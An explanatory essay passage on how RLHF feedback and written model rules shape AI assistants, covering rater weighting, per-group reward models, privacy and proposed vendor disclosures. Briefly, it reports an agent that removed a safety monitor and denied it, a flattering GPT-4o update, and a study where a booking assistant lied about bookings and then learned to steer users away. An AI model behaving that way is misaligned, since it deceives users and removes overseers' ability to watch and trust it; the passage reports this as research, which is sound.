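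Anthropic gives written principles an even more visible part in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution* as crucial to how the company trains Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training, so Anthropic doesn't rely on human feedback alone. Amanda Askell, one of the lead authors, told Axios that it is all right for Claude to say "something that's hard to hear" (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

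Training of this kind can affect a model's behavior in situations it didn't cover. Anthropic found that training on a small set of chats in which a model advised people on ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct to zero in a separate test, where the model acted on its own using software tools. This supports the idea that a developer can teach a model principles it will follow despite bad incentives, although the test didn't measure whether the model flattered users to get good ratings.

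But a rule alone doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery in April 2025, yet the company released the GPT-4o update anyway because no release test checked for flattery. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also admits its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of the Spec. A week before publishing that version, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

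Filtering also has limits. Williams and colleagues used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying that bookings had succeeded, which was easy to spot. But the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding standard safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests.

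Rules also leave many choices to feedback. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance in October so that models could adapt to what people prefer. A rule against flattery doesn't settle how long a refund email should be, how warmly it should apologise, or how often a coding tool should interrupt. Most disagreements between Denise and the call-centre agents are probably about choices like these.

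Finally, somebody has to write the model's rules. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself a way of combining people's preferences, and that its principles can conflict. Anthropic discusses how Claude should balance helpfulness to Anthropic, to the businesses that build on its models and to end users. When Denise uses the tool, the patient is none of these. OpenAI's new version includes care for the people a model's work affects, which would cover him, but he had no more say in that sentence than in the clinics' contract. A smaller vendor that trains an open model on acceptances may have no published rules.

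### Counting people differently

A developer that doesn't want frequent raters to dominate can reweight the feedback. In the first example, it could count each of group A's ratings as one sixth of a rating, so that every person has the same total weight. X would then win 48% of the time instead of 76%.

A developer can also weight feedback by firm or by patient instead of by person. Suppose group A all work for one company and group B work for 12 small firms. If each firm counts equally, group A's share falls to one thirteenth, and X wins only 25% of the time. If each patient counts equally and the call centre serves 90% of them, X wins 83% of the time. There is no formula for choosing between these units, and a vendor that wants to please its largest customer will prefer a different one from a regulator worried about small firms.

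Reweighting also makes the results less certain, because it relies heavily on the few ratings from groups that rarely give feedback. By a standard approximation, the 300 ratings weighted by person are about as informative as 150 equally weighted ones.

Equal weights aren't always fair or accurate, either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that raters differ in expertise and attention as well as values. If nine new employees accept the three-day refund and Denise rejects it, the developer should believe Denise. But her experience matters much less if they disagree about whether to begin an email with "Hi" or "Dear". Pooled training treats both disagreements as noise around one correct answer.

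Some raters are stricter than others, so a 60 out of 100 from Denise may be as much praise as a 90 from a colleague. *PEBS* describes a method that adjusts scores from 0 to 100 for each rater's habits, and relies more on the overall average when a person has given few scores.

Reweighting can also fix errors unrelated to who is in the data. A reward model scores every answer with the same limited set of internal numbers, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank Y above X even if every rater prefers X. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Hollender and Kraiczy showing that suitable weights can prevent this. Other weights reduce the influence of near-identical drafts, such as the wordier copy that changed the winner earlier.

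A developer can train a separate reward model for each group instead of finding one compromise. In the example, group A's model would score X 2.20 higher than Y, and group B's would score X 1.39 lower than Y, so each group could get the reply it prefers. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes an earlier method of this kind, MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to do as well as possible for the worst-off group.

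Small groups supply little data, which makes their preferences hard to learn. If group B has compared X and Y only five times, there is about a 6% chance that most of those choices favour X, even though the group usually prefers Y. Many other pairs of answers would have no ratings from group B. SharedRep-RLHF therefore learns what the groups have in common from everyone's data, and learns their differences from each group's own ratings. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's preferences from a few examples.

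Developers also need to know which groups exist. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), choices between two answers can't in general reveal the mix of raters, so a developer would need people to rank three or more answers. Halpern and colleagues describe conditions under which two such comparisons from each person are enough. With only one comparison each, 100 people who have no preference between X and Y look the same as 50 who strongly prefer X and 50 who strongly prefer Y.

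This conflicts with privacy, because a developer can use two choices from the same person only if it knows that the same person made both. Anthropic removes user IDs from the conversations that people rate, which protects Denise but makes it harder to tell whether 100 ratings came from 100 people or from one. A developer could calculate the weights before it deletes the IDs. Halpern and colleagues add that the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. A vendor could therefore defend recording Denise's 94 seconds as a way to represent her better, though she might reasonably prefer being represented less accurately to being timed.

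Separate models can also bring back the problem of targeting. Someone who rewards bad advice would get a reward model that favors it, and Williams and colleagues expect models fitted to individual users to worsen the effects they found. A model trained only for the clinics would leave out hotels and hobbyists, but it would still learn from the speed target if staff accept drafts to meet it. Group models therefore work best for matters of taste, with the same rules on honesty and harm applying to every group.

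Any method of counting gives people a reason to game it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes standard reward learning as a hidden social welfare function (a rule for how much each person's wishes count) and warns that it can reward strategic answers. If the small clinics understood the first example, they could ask their staff to rate six times as often. The call centre could then do the same, and the vendor would receive far more clicks without learning anything new about patients.

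### What developers would have to publish

Which users give the feedback matters only if groups of users disagree. If group A preferred answer X 90% of the time and group B preferred it 85% of the time, cutting group A's share of the feedback from 80% to 40% would lower the overall preference for X from 89% to 87%, a change nobody would notice. Developers could therefore start by publishing how often different kinds of users disagree about the same pair of answers, with separate figures for facts, tone, length and safety.

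Vendors could also publish each group's share of the feedback, broken down by subscription plan, country, line of work and size of employer, with separate totals for their own staff and paid annotators. These figures should count people as well as ratings, and show what share of the ratings comes from the most active 1% of raters. Frequent raters are a serious problem if that share is 60%, but not if it is 2%. A vendor may not know its users' occupations, but it could ask a random sample. Filtering can change the mixture, so the vendor should report the shares before and after it. For example, a filter that mistakes short or clumsy English for careless feedback could remove many non-native speakers.

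Readers would still learn little from the shares unless developers also disclosed how much weight feedback carries in training. If user ratings affect 1% of the reward, it hardly matters who gave them. Developers may regard the exact formula as a trade secret, but they could give a range for the weight and report how often the highest-rated answer loses to another because it breaks a written rule.

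The most convincing disclosure would be an experiment in which a developer trains the same model twice, once counting every rating equally and once counting every person equally, with the same rules and filters. The developer could then publish how many answers changed and which version each group preferred in a blind comparison. If almost nothing changed, critics could stop worrying about who submits the ratings. If small clinics clearly preferred the second model and a call centre preferred the first, the developer would have to explain why it sells the first to everyone.
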